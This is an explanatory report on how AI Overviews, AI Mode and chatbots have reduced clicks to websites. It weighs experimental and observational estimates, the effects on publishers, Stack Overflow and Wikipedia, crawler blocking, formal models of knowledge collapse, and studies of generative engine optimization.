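The obvious method, comparing a site's traffic before and after Google introduced AI Overviews, can be misleading, as Wikipedia's figures show. Google made overviews a standard part of US search in May 2024. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, counted visits from search engines to about 500,000 Wikipedia articles that exist in both English and German. The average English article got 4,222 visits a month in the five months before the change and 3,559 a month in the rest of the year, a fall of 16 percent.

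But visits to the German versions also fell, by 11 percent, and Google didn't start showing overviews by default in the European Union until 2025. Something else must have reduced the German visits, and it probably affected the English ones too. If the English articles had lost only 11 percent, they would have averaged about 3,764 visits. The actual figure was 5.45 percent lower. The same comparison with French gives a gap of 4.82 percent.

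This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that visits in the two languages would have changed by the same percentage without overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's German comparison has a fairly narrow margin for error. They calculate that it holds up as long as visits in the two languages drifted apart after May, for reasons other than overviews, by no more than 40 percent of the largest drift before May.

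*AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (Law, 2026) makes a similar adjustment using data from Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools. Ahrefs measured how often people clicked the first result for 150,000 search terms that triggered an overview in December 2025. The rate had fallen from 7.3 to 1.6 percent in two years, a drop of 78 percent. For another 150,000 informational terms, which didn't trigger overviews, it had also fallen by nearly half, from 7.6 to 3.9 percent. The same proportional decline would have left the first group at 3.7 percent, and its actual rate was 58 percent lower than that.

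This adjustment is incomplete because the two groups contain different kinds of searches. Xu and colleagues found that overviews appear on most searches phrased as questions but on only 9.5 percent of others. Someone who asks when a treaty was signed may need only the date, which an ordinary results page often shows, while someone who types a bank's name wants its website.

Search habits also change in the meantime. UCLA Anderson Review describes research linking chatbot adoption to fewer web searches, which would reduce visits to websites even if Google had never introduced overviews.

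### An experiment that hid the overviews

Deciding at random who sees overviews deals with both problems. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, managed this without Google's help. They recruited US desktop users through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and had them install an extension for Google's Chrome browser. Between 7 January and 10 February 2026, 1,065 people took part for two weeks each. The extension assigned them at random to three groups:

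- 396 people saw Google's results as usual.
- 374 people saw the results without AI Overviews. The extension removed each overview and moved the other results up to fill the space.
- 295 people went to AI Mode for every search.

The extension recorded when Google tried to show an overview, even if the extension then hid it, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kinds of search in the first two groups. More than 95 percent of people in those groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

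The researchers published a draft in April and revised it in June. PPC Land gives the revised figures, which are based on 68,089 searches instead of 70,132. Every row after the first covers only searches that triggered an overview.

| | April draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that triggered an overview | 42% | 41% |
| Organic clicks per search, overview shown | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Organic clicks per search, overview hidden | 0.61 | 0.62 |
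| Reduction in organic clicks | 38% | 39.8% |
| Zero-click searches, overview shown | 72% | 73% |
| Zero-click searches, overview hidden | 54% | 54% |
| Increase in zero-click searches | 33% | 34.5% |

A zero-click search here is one without an organic click, so a search in which the user clicked only an ad counts as zero-click.

On searches that didn't trigger an overview, the extension had nothing to hide, so the two groups should have clicked at similar rates. They averaged 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search, a difference that could be due to chance.

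Simply comparing searches with and without an overview would have overstated the effect on zero-click searches. Among people who saw Google as usual, searches with an overview were 44 percent more likely to be zero-click, compared with a true effect of 33 percent, because the questions that trigger overviews were already somewhat less likely to lead to a click. For the number of clicks, the same comparison gave a 40 percent reduction, very close to the experimental result.

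Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page, where Google puts more than 80 percent of them. Hiding these top overviews raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding the ones lower down made no difference. Google decides where each overview goes, so part of this difference could come from the kinds of questions that get an overview at the top. The first unpaid result lost the most clicks, getting 0.12 per search instead of 0.23 when an overview was at the top. That is a loss of nearly half, not far from Ahrefs's 58 percent.

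According to PPC Land, the June revision found a clear effect on searches for information, which made up 71 percent of the total. For searches aimed at reaching a particular site or buying something, the effect could have been zero, though there were far fewer of these.

In both groups, sponsored links got about 20 clicks per 1,000 searches with an overview. The overviews therefore reduced visits to websites without measurably reducing Google's ad clicks, so the cannibalisation that Taylor modelled gives Google little reason to limit them. Agarwal and Sen acknowledge that they could have missed a small change. PPC Land also cites the marketing agency Seer Interactive, which found that paid click rates on searches with overviews fell 68 percent between June 2024 and September 2025, but this was a before-and-after comparison across 42 organisations.

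### Ninety-seven lost clicks per 1,000 searches

The total loss depends on how often overviews appear and how many clicks each one removes. In the April draft, 420 of every 1,000 searches triggered an overview, and each overview removed 0.23 clicks (0.61 − 0.38). That makes about 97 lost clicks per 1,000 searches. The June figures give just over 100.

Each participant's totals provide a check. People who saw overviews averaged 98 searches and 16 organic clicks from searches that triggered an overview. People who didn't see them averaged 93 searches and 23.5 such clicks. The group that saw overviews therefore made about 90 fewer of these clicks per 1,000 total searches.

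The other 580 searches brought websites about 365 clicks. Without overviews, sites would have received about 620 clicks from all 1,000 searches, so the loss of 97 was about 16 percent. The 38 percent in the headline applies only to searches with an overview. If Google showed overviews on 60 percent of searches and each overview had the same effect, the loss would rise to about 138 clicks.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that an ad-funded site earns roughly $9 to $31 per 1,000 page views. At those rates, 97 lost visits would cost sites about 90 cents to $3. Only sites that run ads would lose this income, and Xu and colleagues found display ads on at least half of the pages that overviews cited.

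### Satisfied users may still have the wrong answer

After the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen asked participants how satisfied they were with Google Search, how good its information was and how easy that information was to find. Overviews had removed a large share of clicks to websites, but people with and without them gave almost identical average scores of about 4 out of 5.

The survey could detect a large change, because people in the AI Mode group gave scores about a point lower, but it might have missed a small one. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal told Seufert that people could have enjoyed a slight gain in convenience at the time and forgotten it two weeks later.

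The most important limit for our purposes is that nobody checked whether participants got the right answer. A participant who read the wrong year for Bob Marley's museum in an overview would probably have been satisfied, and one without the overview might have found the same mistake on a website. The survey results therefore don't show whether overviews left people better informed, worse informed or neither.

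A repeat of the experiment could measure this fairly cheaply. The researchers would give all participants the same ten factual questions to look up during the two weeks and pay a bonus for correct answers. If the groups were the same size as before, each would produce nearly 4,000 answers, roughly enough to distinguish an error rate of 10 percent from one of 12 percent. Some of the questions would need to be ones that overviews are known to answer badly.

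The sample in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) was also limited to people using Chrome on a desktop computer, while about two-thirds of searches take place on phones. Agarwal and Sen had registered a plan for about 1,500 participants but ended up with fewer. The effect was larger for people over 37 than for younger ones (0.32 clicks per search compared with 0.18), so a sample with a different mix of ages would give a different average.

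Two weeks is a short time, but some evidence suggests the effect lasts a little longer. Sen told Seufert that the researchers then swapped the first two groups and got consistent results from the roughly 60 percent of people who kept the extension. Users may still learn to scroll past overviews, or come to rely on them more. Google has started making the links in overviews more prominent, and nobody outside the company knows yet what difference that makes.

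### Why other estimates differ

Researchers at the Pew Research Center found a similar effect a year earlier by observing people without changing what they saw. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Participants clicked a search result on 8 percent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for query length and form and for differences between users.

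Both rates are much lower than in Agarwal and Sen's experiment because Pew counted differently. It looked only at what people did immediately after each visit to a results page, and it counted a return to the same page as a second visit. Pew also collected the results pages in April, so some may not have matched what people saw in March.

Pew found that only 1 percent of visits led to a click on a source cited in the overview, while Agarwal and Sen report that such links produced about 8 percent of clicks in the experiment. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the first is a share of visits and the second is a share of clicks. In Pew's data, there was one click on a cited source for every eight on the ordinary results, so cited sources received about 11 percent of the clicks on pages with an overview.

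SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) put the zero-click share of searches at 68 percent in early 2026, up from 60 percent in 2024. SparkToro counts visits to ads, YouTube videos and Google Maps as clicks, so its definition of zero-click is narrower than UCLA Anderson Review's description suggested. It counts a search as zero-click if the user's next step is another search. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Traffic To Open Web Drops To 23%, Data Shows*, 39 percent of searches ended with no further action and 29 percent led to a new search.

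For every 1,000 searches, 232 clicks reached the open web, not counting clicks on ads or Google's own services. At least 76.8 percent of searches sent nobody to an independent site, compared with 60 percent for people in the experiment who saw Google as usual. Phones probably explain much of the gap, since they get two-thirds of the weight in SparkToro's figures.

SparkToro attributes the rise since 2024 mainly to AI Overviews. In the experiment, an overview made a search 18 percentage points more likely to be zero-click. As a rough estimate, if overviews appear on a fifth of searches, which is about what SparkToro assumes, they would add 3.6 points, or half of the rise. They would have to appear on 42 percent of searches to account for all of it. But SparkToro's 2024 and 2026 figures come from different companies' panels, so some of the rise may come from differences between the panels.

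The largest losses appear in data from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that over two years, visits from search engines fell by 60 percent at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 daily page views, 47 percent at medium-sized sites and 22 percent at large ones.

Overviews probably aren't the only cause of the 60 percent loss at small sites. Even if every search that might lead to a small site triggered one, the site would lose about 40 percent of its visits at the average effect found in the experiment. Overviews would have to reduce visits to small sites by much more than average to explain the whole loss. Chartbeat's figures would also reflect changes to Google's rankings, a move to chatbots and falling interest in a site's subject.

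Chartbeat's data had looked very different seven months earlier, when Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* (2025) reported that Google traffic to 565 US and UK news sites had been stable for several years. That traffic included visits from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles that people see without searching, so growth in Discover could have hidden a fall in visits from search.

The 5 percent estimate for Wikipedia, at the other end of the range, covers all its visits from search engines, including those from searches that showed no overview and from countries that didn't have overviews yet. About 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If all the loss fell on US readers, their visits from search would have dropped by about 13 percent, which is close to the 16 percent we calculated from the experiment. The real US figure was probably lower, because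 Google introduced overviews in other countries during 2024.

The Wikipedia estimate has also varied considerably. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier version that put the loss at about 15 percent, and a comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gives 16.5 percent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use the Japanese result only to support the direction of the effect, because the two audiences differ so much.

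Some sites may even gain from overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point to research that found more people commented on Reddit after overviews arrived. Reddit seldom ranks among the top ordinary results, so it had fewer clicks to lose, and overviews cite it often.

### Testing Google's replies

Google disputes most of these findings. According to PPC Land, it said Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google also objects to how the Wikipedia study measured referrals. Complaints about the choice of searches carry less weight against Agarwal and Sen's study, because its participants typed their own queries and were randomly shown overviews or not.

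Liz Reid, who leads search at Google, has said that the total number of organic clicks is "relatively stable". The total could hold steady while clicks per search fall, as long as people search more. The experiment gives little sign that overviews lead to enough extra searches to make up the loss. Over two weeks, people who saw overviews made about five more searches than people who didn't, which could be chance, but they made 51 organic clicks compared with 60. Google may have gained searches for other reasons, so Reid could be right about the total even though overviews reduce clicks to sites. Google hasn't published the data needed to settle this.

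Reid has also said that overviews mostly remove "bounce clicks", in which someone visits a page, picks up a fact and leaves. If so, the extra clicks that people made without overviews should have led to unusually short visits. For example, if 20 percent of 370 clicks with overviews were bounces, and the 250 extra clicks without overviews were all bounces, the bounce share without overviews would be 52 percent.

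Agarwal and Sen, however, found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often people used the back button to return to Google, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything on the page, or how long they stayed, according to PPC Land. By these measures, the clicks that overviews removed seem to have been about as valuable to sites as the ones that remained.

Google also claims that clicks on links within overviews are of higher quality. The experiment provides little evidence on this because those links produced too few clicks to analyse. Sen also told Seufert that the researchers couldn't see whether people went on to buy anything, so Google may be measuring something they missed.

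Wilson-Beales (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, that Google had begun showing site owners how many clicks they get from its AI features. Google says that half of the sites that appear in those features every day have a higher click rate there than in search overall. Most of the sites Wilson-Beales checked did not, though they weren't a representative sample.

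Even if Google is right, a higher click rate doesn't show that overviews bring sites more visitors. People might click a site's links 3 percent of the time in overviews and 2 percent of the time in search overall. But if the people who saw the overviews would have clicked 5 percent of the time without them, the site has lost two-fifths of the visits it would have had from those people.

One site tried to measure how many clicks it loses to AI answers by opting out of Google's AI features. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reports that the site's ordinary listings may have gained some clicks as a result. The test shows how many clicks the site gets from taking part in these features, but not how many it loses to AI overviews, because Google can still answer the same questions using other sites.

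### How many visits chatbots send back

Chatbots also link to sources, but so far they have sent websites very few readers to replace the ones lost. Search Engine Land's *Small publisher search traffic fell 60% over two years* reports that visits from ChatGPT to sites in Chartbeat's data tripled in a year but made up less than 1 percent of traffic. Page views from Google Search fell by 34 percent over the same period. A site that had been getting 30 of every 100 page views from Google Search would have lost about ten of them and gained fewer than one from ChatGPT.

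AI Mode sends websites more visitors than that, but fewer than ordinary search. In the experiment, it produced 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for people who saw Google as usual. Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory because many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or found ways to avoid it. They also counted a whole conversation as one search, which overstates AI Mode's clicks per search.

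If the difference is about right, websites lose 160 clicks for every 1,000 searches that move to AI Mode, on top of those they already lose to overviews. SparkToro found that only 0.34 percent of searches reached AI Mode in early 2026, but Google said its use was more than doubling every quarter. At that rate, AI Mode would handle at least 5 percent of searches within a year.

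## Tracing lost traffic to the quality of sources

Lost clicks make answers less accurate only if sites lose income, they cut back on original work as a result, engines then have worse pages to retrieve, and those pages lead to worse answers.

The effect on income depends on how a site earns its money. The New York Times got 36.5 percent of its traffic from organic search in April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review. If overviews took 16 percent of those visits, the average loss calculated from Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the Times would lose about 6 percent of its traffic but a smaller share of its income, because subscribers pay for much of its work. A travel blog that got 90 percent of its visits from search and all its income from ads would lose about 14 percent of its income. The loss could reach 36 percent if every search that led to the blog triggered an overview.

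### What publishers blame for cuts and closures

The Planet D, a travel blog founded in 2008, closed after overviews arrived. It told Bloomberg that it lost half its traffic in the months after Google launched them, according to AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic*. It laid off staff, and its traffic then fell by another 90 percent. The total loss was about 95 percent, more than twice the effect that Agarwal and Sen found on searches with an overview. Google may also have ranked the blog lower, and the layoffs may have caused some of the later loss if the remaining staff published less.

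The causes are harder to identify at larger companies. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's organic search traffic fell 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025, and that this led it to cut 21 percent of its staff. But overviews were a standard part of US search for only the last 11 months of that period. The same article quotes "decimation of search traffic" as the reason Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026, but that phrase could include losses unrelated to AI answers.

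When the advertising company Mediavine announced layoffs, its chief executive, Eric Hochberger, said only that the landscape for publishers was "evolving rapidly". AdExchanger's *Pruning The Mediavine; Shoppers Aren't Clicking Amazon's AI Ads* named AI search as the obvious culprit. Futurism's *Ghost Town* reports an estimate by the marketing firm Growtika that the technology site Digital Trends lost 97 percent of its US traffic from Google in under two years. Growtika said traffic data couldn't prove the cause and also pointed to a ranking change that favoured Reddit.

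A publisher can lose ad income because fewer people visit or because advertisers pay less for each visit. Suppose a site's ad income falls from $1 million (50 million page views at $20 per thousand) to $640,000 (40 million at $16). At the old price, 40 million views would have earned $800,000, so lost traffic accounts for $200,000 of the fall and lower ad prices account for the other $160,000. If 6 million of the 10 million lost views used to come from social media, lost search traffic accounts for at most $80,000 of the total $360,000 fall.

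Publishers seldom release figures this detailed, but visits by channel offer a partial check. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, studied 30 large newspaper sites. Before Google launched AI overviews in May 2024, the sites were losing direct visits, in which people go straight to the site, while visits from search held steady. Those losses therefore had some cause other than AI answers on the results page. After the launch, both kinds of visit fell, although a change to Google's rankings in August may have contributed.

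The same newspapers showed little sign of producing less up to May 2024, when the main data end. Zhao and Berman found no sudden drop in job advertisements for editorial staff after ChatGPT's release, and the editorial share of all postings rose. The sites didn't publish more text, but interactive elements on their pages increased by 68 percent relative to retail sites. These findings don't rule out later cuts, and they provide little evidence about small sites, which have lost the most search traffic.

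### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

The best measurements of falling output come from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, found that three years after ChatGPT's release, new questions about 30 programming languages were about 80 percent below their earlier trend. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research that found a 25 percent drop in activity within six months of the release.

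This comparison has no control group, so other causes could have contributed. But Han and colleagues found steeper declines in languages that already had many questions, which gave models the most material to learn from. They also cite research showing no comparable decline on Reddit, so people weren't simply abandoning online communities.

Easy questions declined fastest. A language model sorted 54,600 questions about Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33 percent of the total to 7 percent, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent.

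Even so, the number of advanced questions probably fell. Of every 100 questions expected from the earlier trend, about 15 would have been advanced. If only 20 arrived and 54 percent of them were advanced, there were about 11 advanced questions, a drop of over a quarter. Basic questions would have dropped from 33 to between one and two. This is a rough estimate because the 80 percent figure covers all 30 languages, and Python declined more than the less common ones.

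The loss of a basic question may do no harm if the site already has a good answer to it. The loss matters more when software changes make the old answers wrong, because a model then needs new ones.

Advertising had little to do with this decline. Stack Overflow's contributors are unpaid volunteers, and people seem to have stopped posting because they could ask a chatbot instead. A site's output can therefore fall without any loss of income, and paying the site's owner for its data wouldn't necessarily bring the questions back.

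### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia has lost readers, but the evidence that it has lost contributors is much weaker. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported in 2025 that human page views had fallen by roughly 8 percent in a year and blamed generative AI and social media, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The 5 percent loss of search visits that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate covers only the effect of overviews.

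*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost views compared with other articles after the chatbot's launch. They may also have received fewer edits, but the evidence was inconclusive. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) found an immediate fall in activity when ChatGPT came out. On the pages where editors discuss articles and set policy, it found no lasting change beyond what the trend in article edits would predict.

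Contributions could still fall later, since editors start out as readers. Wikipedia carries no ads, so any such effect would come from losing volunteers and donors.

### How good answers could reduce the supply of knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a formal model in which accurate AI advice could erode the knowledge that people and AI both depend on. Each decision in the model needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and personal knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. People who make an effort to learn produce some of each, but they do it for the personal knowledge, because one person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect their own decisions.

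AI then supplies personal knowledge directly, so people make less effort and add less to the common stock. Meanwhile the world changes, and old knowledge goes out of date. If X is the precision of general knowledge, A is what people add in one period and D is how much the world changes, then

1 / (next period's X) = 1 / (X + A) + D

Suppose X is 5, A is 5 and D is 0.1. The right-hand side is 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.2, so X stays at 5. If AI cuts A to 2, X falls to about 4.1 in the next period. It would eventually settle at about 3.6 if people kept adding 2. But personal knowledge is less useful to people who have less general knowledge, so they make even less effort, and A falls further.

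The size of this effect depends on how strongly people respond to the reward for learning. If a 1 percent fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4 percent, general knowledge settles at a lower level. If it reduces effort by more than 4 percent and the AI's accuracy passes a threshold, general knowledge declines to nothing. In both cases, under a mild technical condition, making AI more accurate benefits people in the long run up to a point, then makes them worse off. The figure of 4 comes from the form of the equations, not from data.

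The basic model also assumes that AI neither adds to general knowledge nor helps people share it. Answer engines do help people share it, and Acemoglu and colleagues find that better sharing always makes people better off and collapse less likely. An engine could therefore raise the risk of collapse in one way and lower it in another, and the model can't show which effect is larger in practice.

Others have questioned the model's assumptions about people. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that collapse is unlikely if professional norms, curiosity or obligations keep people working when the reward falls. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, and argues that adding older people alongside younger ones would change its conclusions about collapse.

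In that model, no company decides how good the AI should be. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) adds a company that earns money from each user and pays to update its AI with new data. Users choose between the AI and a forum, which is more useful when more people take part.

In a simplified version of the paper's example, the AI's answers are worth 3 to users when fresh and lose half their value each period. A full forum is worth 1 per period, and an empty one is worth nothing. If everyone starts with the AI, even its outdated answers are better than an empty forum, so nobody leaves and the company has no reason to pay for an update. After six periods, users have received a total of about 5.9 from the AI. The full forum would have given them 6, and the gap keeps growing.

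Users are worse off when their total benefit with the AI is less than the full forum alone would have provided. But in the original example, the company earns the most by updating in 7 of 20 periods, and users are better off than they would be without the AI. Current answer engines search the live web, so their answers go out of date more slowly, but they can't retrieve explanations that nobody has posted.

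### Publishers that block AI crawlers

Engines can also lose access to good pages that still exist. A website's robots.txt file lists which crawlers may copy its pages, but crawlers can ignore it. Some AI crawlers collect text for training, while others fetch pages to answer a question someone has just asked.

As NewsGuard's Isis Blachez said, reliable sites block AI crawlers far more often than unreliable ones do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60 percent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23 percent in September 2023.

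Blocks on retrieval crawlers matter most for answer engines. Search Engine Journal reports that 79 percent of 100 top US and UK news sites blocked at least one training crawler, and 71 percent blocked at least one retrieval crawler. But many publishers treat the two differently. FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent* counted 39 large publishers that fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler but only 16 that fully blocked its search crawler.

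Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* quotes The Telegraph's Harry Clarkson-Bennett as saying that publishers block because there is "almost no value exchange". But blocking may reduce their traffic. Zhao and Berman compared newspapers that had begun blocking with ones that started later or never did. Traffic fell by about 7 percent within six weeks of blocking. The estimate from a panel of human users was similar but could be due to chance, and after about 20 weeks the effect was no longer statistically significant.

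The researchers suggest that AI answers mentioned the blocked newspapers less often, so fewer people thought to visit them. This effect seems too slow to explain a fall in traffic within six weeks, since blocking a training crawler can't remove a newspaper from a model that has already learned from it. Blocking retrieval crawlers could reduce mentions sooner, but few people used AI search in 2023.

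It is also unclear whether blocking makes engines use weaker sources. For *Revealed* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, put 100 news queries to several AI tools. It found that the BBC, which has tried to block AI companies, didn't appear in ChatGPT's or Gemini's answers. ChatGPT cited the Guardian in 58 percent of its answers, followed by Reuters, the Independent and the Financial Times. In this small test, ChatGPT mostly replaced one reliable source with others. That would be harder with a local story that only one outlet had covered.

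Some sites still appear in answers after they block AI crawlers. CNBC blocks three of OpenAI's crawlers, yet it appeared 1,298 times in the citation data described in PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers doesn't stop citations*. Engines can also find a story elsewhere. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) tested four models on 140 Canadian news articles and found that they readily covered paywalled stories, usually by retrieving a free version from another outlet. The reader may get accurate information this way, but the newsroom that did the reporting gets neither traffic nor credit.

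### The case that the losses matter little

Much of the lost work may have had little value. Many websites existed to answer simple questions, such as what time a match starts, and readers lose little if an engine answers them instead. The disappearance of basic questions from Stack Overflow fits this view. Publishers that can no longer earn enough from such pages may turn to subscriptions and spend more on reporting that an overview can't replace. AI companies can also pay for the material they need, as OpenAI has done with Stack Overflow.

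However, easy pages may have been paying for difficult ones. Suppose a newspaper's quick-answer pages earn $300,000 a year and cost $100,000 to produce. The $200,000 profit covers the $150,000 the newspaper loses on a court reporter. If overviews halve the income from the quick-answer pages, the profit falls to $50,000, and the newspaper can no longer afford the reporter. It would still publish the thin pages, but without the original reporting they had funded.

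Subscriptions can fund good reporting, but if the full story is behind a paywall, an answer engine may have to rely on a shorter free version that leaves out the qualifications. Licensing could solve this for large publishers, but small sites have less to offer and less bargaining power.

### How to measure the effect on answers

None of these studies follows a site's lost income through to the accuracy of answers. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) comes closest to testing the last step. It compared models trained with and without the sites that had opted out of crawling, and found minimal differences in performance as of January 2025. But it tested only training, not what engines retrieve, and the sites it removed had opted out rather than closed.

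Local newspapers would allow a more direct test. An auditor could match towns whose only newspaper had closed with similar towns whose newspaper had survived. The auditor would ask answer engines about council decisions, court cases and school changes in each town, and check the answers against official records. Half the questions would concern events before the closure and half events after it.

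Suppose the error rate on later events is 30 percent in towns that lost their newspaper and 23 percent in the others, while the rate on earlier events is 20 percent in both. The closures would account for seven percentage points of the error rate in the towns that lost their newspaper. If the two groups also differed on earlier events, the auditor would have to subtract that difference, because it could come from old articles going offline or from poorer records in those towns.

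By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 20 percent error rate from a 25 percent one takes about 1,100 answers in each group. The true number would be higher because errors tend to cluster by town. Asking ten questions about each of 200 towns is therefore better than asking 100 questions about each of 20.

The auditor should count abstentions separately from errors. Scoring the cited pages would also help. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides eight measures for this, including accuracy, objectivity and freshness. If the pages got worse but the answers didn't, the engine would be compensating for its poorer sources.

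A quicker version doesn't require any newspaper to close. A researcher with their own retrieval system could ask it the same questions with a town's newspaper in the index and again without it. This isolates the newspaper's contribution, but it doesn't account for any new site that would have replaced the newspaper.

Neither test shows why a newspaper closed. To blame a closure on AI answers, researchers would also need the newspaper's financial accounts and its traffic by channel, so they could separate the effect of lost search visits from the effects of falling ad prices and lost social media traffic.

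The checklist for grading answers should come partly from residents and recordings of council meetings. After a local newspaper closes, an engine may rely on the council's press releases. Its answers could then be true and well sourced but leave out whatever the council preferred not to mention.

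## Checking how websites compete to be cited

An answer can favour a seller even on an engine that carries no ads. A council's press release can become the best page about the council's own decisions without the council paying the answer engine, and many businesses try to get their own pages into the same position through generative engine optimization.

### What it pays to publish

Because engines retrieve passages rather than whole pages, a short, direct statement may do better than a careful page. Suppose two sites explain how to clear a green pool. The first opens with "To clear a green pool, run a robotic vacuum for two days". The second explains how to tell algae from copper, gives the chlorine dose three paragraphs later, and warns in a separate section about mixing chlorine with acid. The first site's sentence answers the question by itself, so it may match the question better than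 any single passage from the second. If the engine does use the second site, it may include the dose but leave out the warning.

A page can be both direct and careful, but this takes extra editing. Fast Company Middle East advises editors to state qualifications and conclusions outright, because a model may drop a single "alleged" that human readers would understand to cover a whole sequence of events.

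Whether that work pays depends on how a site earns money. Suppose 10,000 people read an answer that cites a page about pool vacuums, and 1 percent of them click through. If the page belongs to an independent testing site that earns $20 per thousand visits, the site makes $2. If it belongs to a vacuum maker, and one reader in 1,000 buys a vacuum at a $50 profit, the maker earns $500, even if no buyer clicked. Answers that replace visits therefore hurt the tester much more than the maker.

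### Product reviews before AI answers

Websites were already competing in a similar way for places in ordinary search results. For *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) repeatedly ran 7,392 searches such as "best headphones" between August 2022 and September 2023 and looked for affiliate links, which earn a site a commission for sending customers to a shop. These links appeared on 29 percent of the pages in Google's results and 42 percent of those in Bing's, compared with about 2 percent in a large collection of popular web pages.

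That comparison exaggerates the engines' preference, because only 7 percent of the pages in the collection were reviews. A simple research engine that ranks pages by matching words is a fairer baseline. It returned affiliate pages 18 percent of the time, though it found fewer reviews.

Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average and used more repetitive language. Of the 45 sites the researchers examined from Google's results, they classed only one as an authentic review site and 11 as review farms or spam. They didn't test whether the recommended products were good.

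Google's ranking updates often removed spam sites, but pages full of affiliate links gradually returned between updates. Google's results still improved somewhat over the year by this measure, so the study only partly supports the complaint in its title.

### Whether rewriting a page works

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "generative engine optimization" and ran the first large test of the practice. They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each question and had a model rewrite one of those pages in nine ways. They measured the page's share of the words in the answer, giving more weight to early sentences, so that in a five-sentence answer the first sentence counted more than twice as much as the last.

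An unaltered page got a 19.3 percent share, close to the 20 percent we would expect from an even split among five sources. Adding quotations raised its share to 27.2 percent, the roughly 40 percent relative improvement that the study is known for. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2 percent, while repeating keywords, an old search trick, lowered it to 17.7 percent.

This measure doesn't depend on whether the additions are true. In one example, the rewritten page credited a claim about Swiss chocolate to "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and its visibility more than doubled, as it would have even if no such group existed.

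When all five pages added citations, the fifth-ranked page gained 115 percent in visibility and the top one lost 30 percent. Aggarwal and colleagues welcome this as a chance for small sites that can't match the reputation of large ones. But it could make answers worse if the top page ranked first because it was reliable.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker effects when it measured how early an answer cited the page. Only three of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a significant gain, and none of the three involved answering questions. Adding statistics moved pages about general web questions down by half a place. Putting a page first in the material given to the model moved it up by 0.87 places, compared with 0.10 for the best rewriting method.

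The two results are compatible because a page can fill more of an answer without being its first source. Puerto and colleagues' finding suggests that ordinary search ranking still matters more than wording. They also found that the gains from rewriting shrank towards zero as more competitors used the same method.

Both studies started with pages the engine had already retrieved. According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), most research in this field keeps the set of candidate pages fixed in this way, so it can't show whether rewriting a page helps an engine find it.

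In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to real conditions by publishing product pages for 80 fictional brands. Each brand had six versions of one product with the same specifications, one with the original text and five rewritten by different methods. If wording made no difference, each version would come first about 17 percent of the time. The version rewritten by the best method, CORE, which repeatedly revises text in response to a model's rankings, came first for 76 percent of brands on ChatGPT, 68 percent on Grok and 66 percent on Gemini.

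These gains were fragile. With equal prices, CORE won 83 percent of the time on Gemini when the links were in random order, but only 24 and 29 percent in two fixed orders. Claude, which received the text without visiting the pages, tended to rank CORE last. The ChatGPT result may also be too high because the researchers used ChatGPT's own rankings to improve the pages that lost. They gave the engines the web addresses, so even this study mostly tested how engines rank the pages they are given, not which pages they find.

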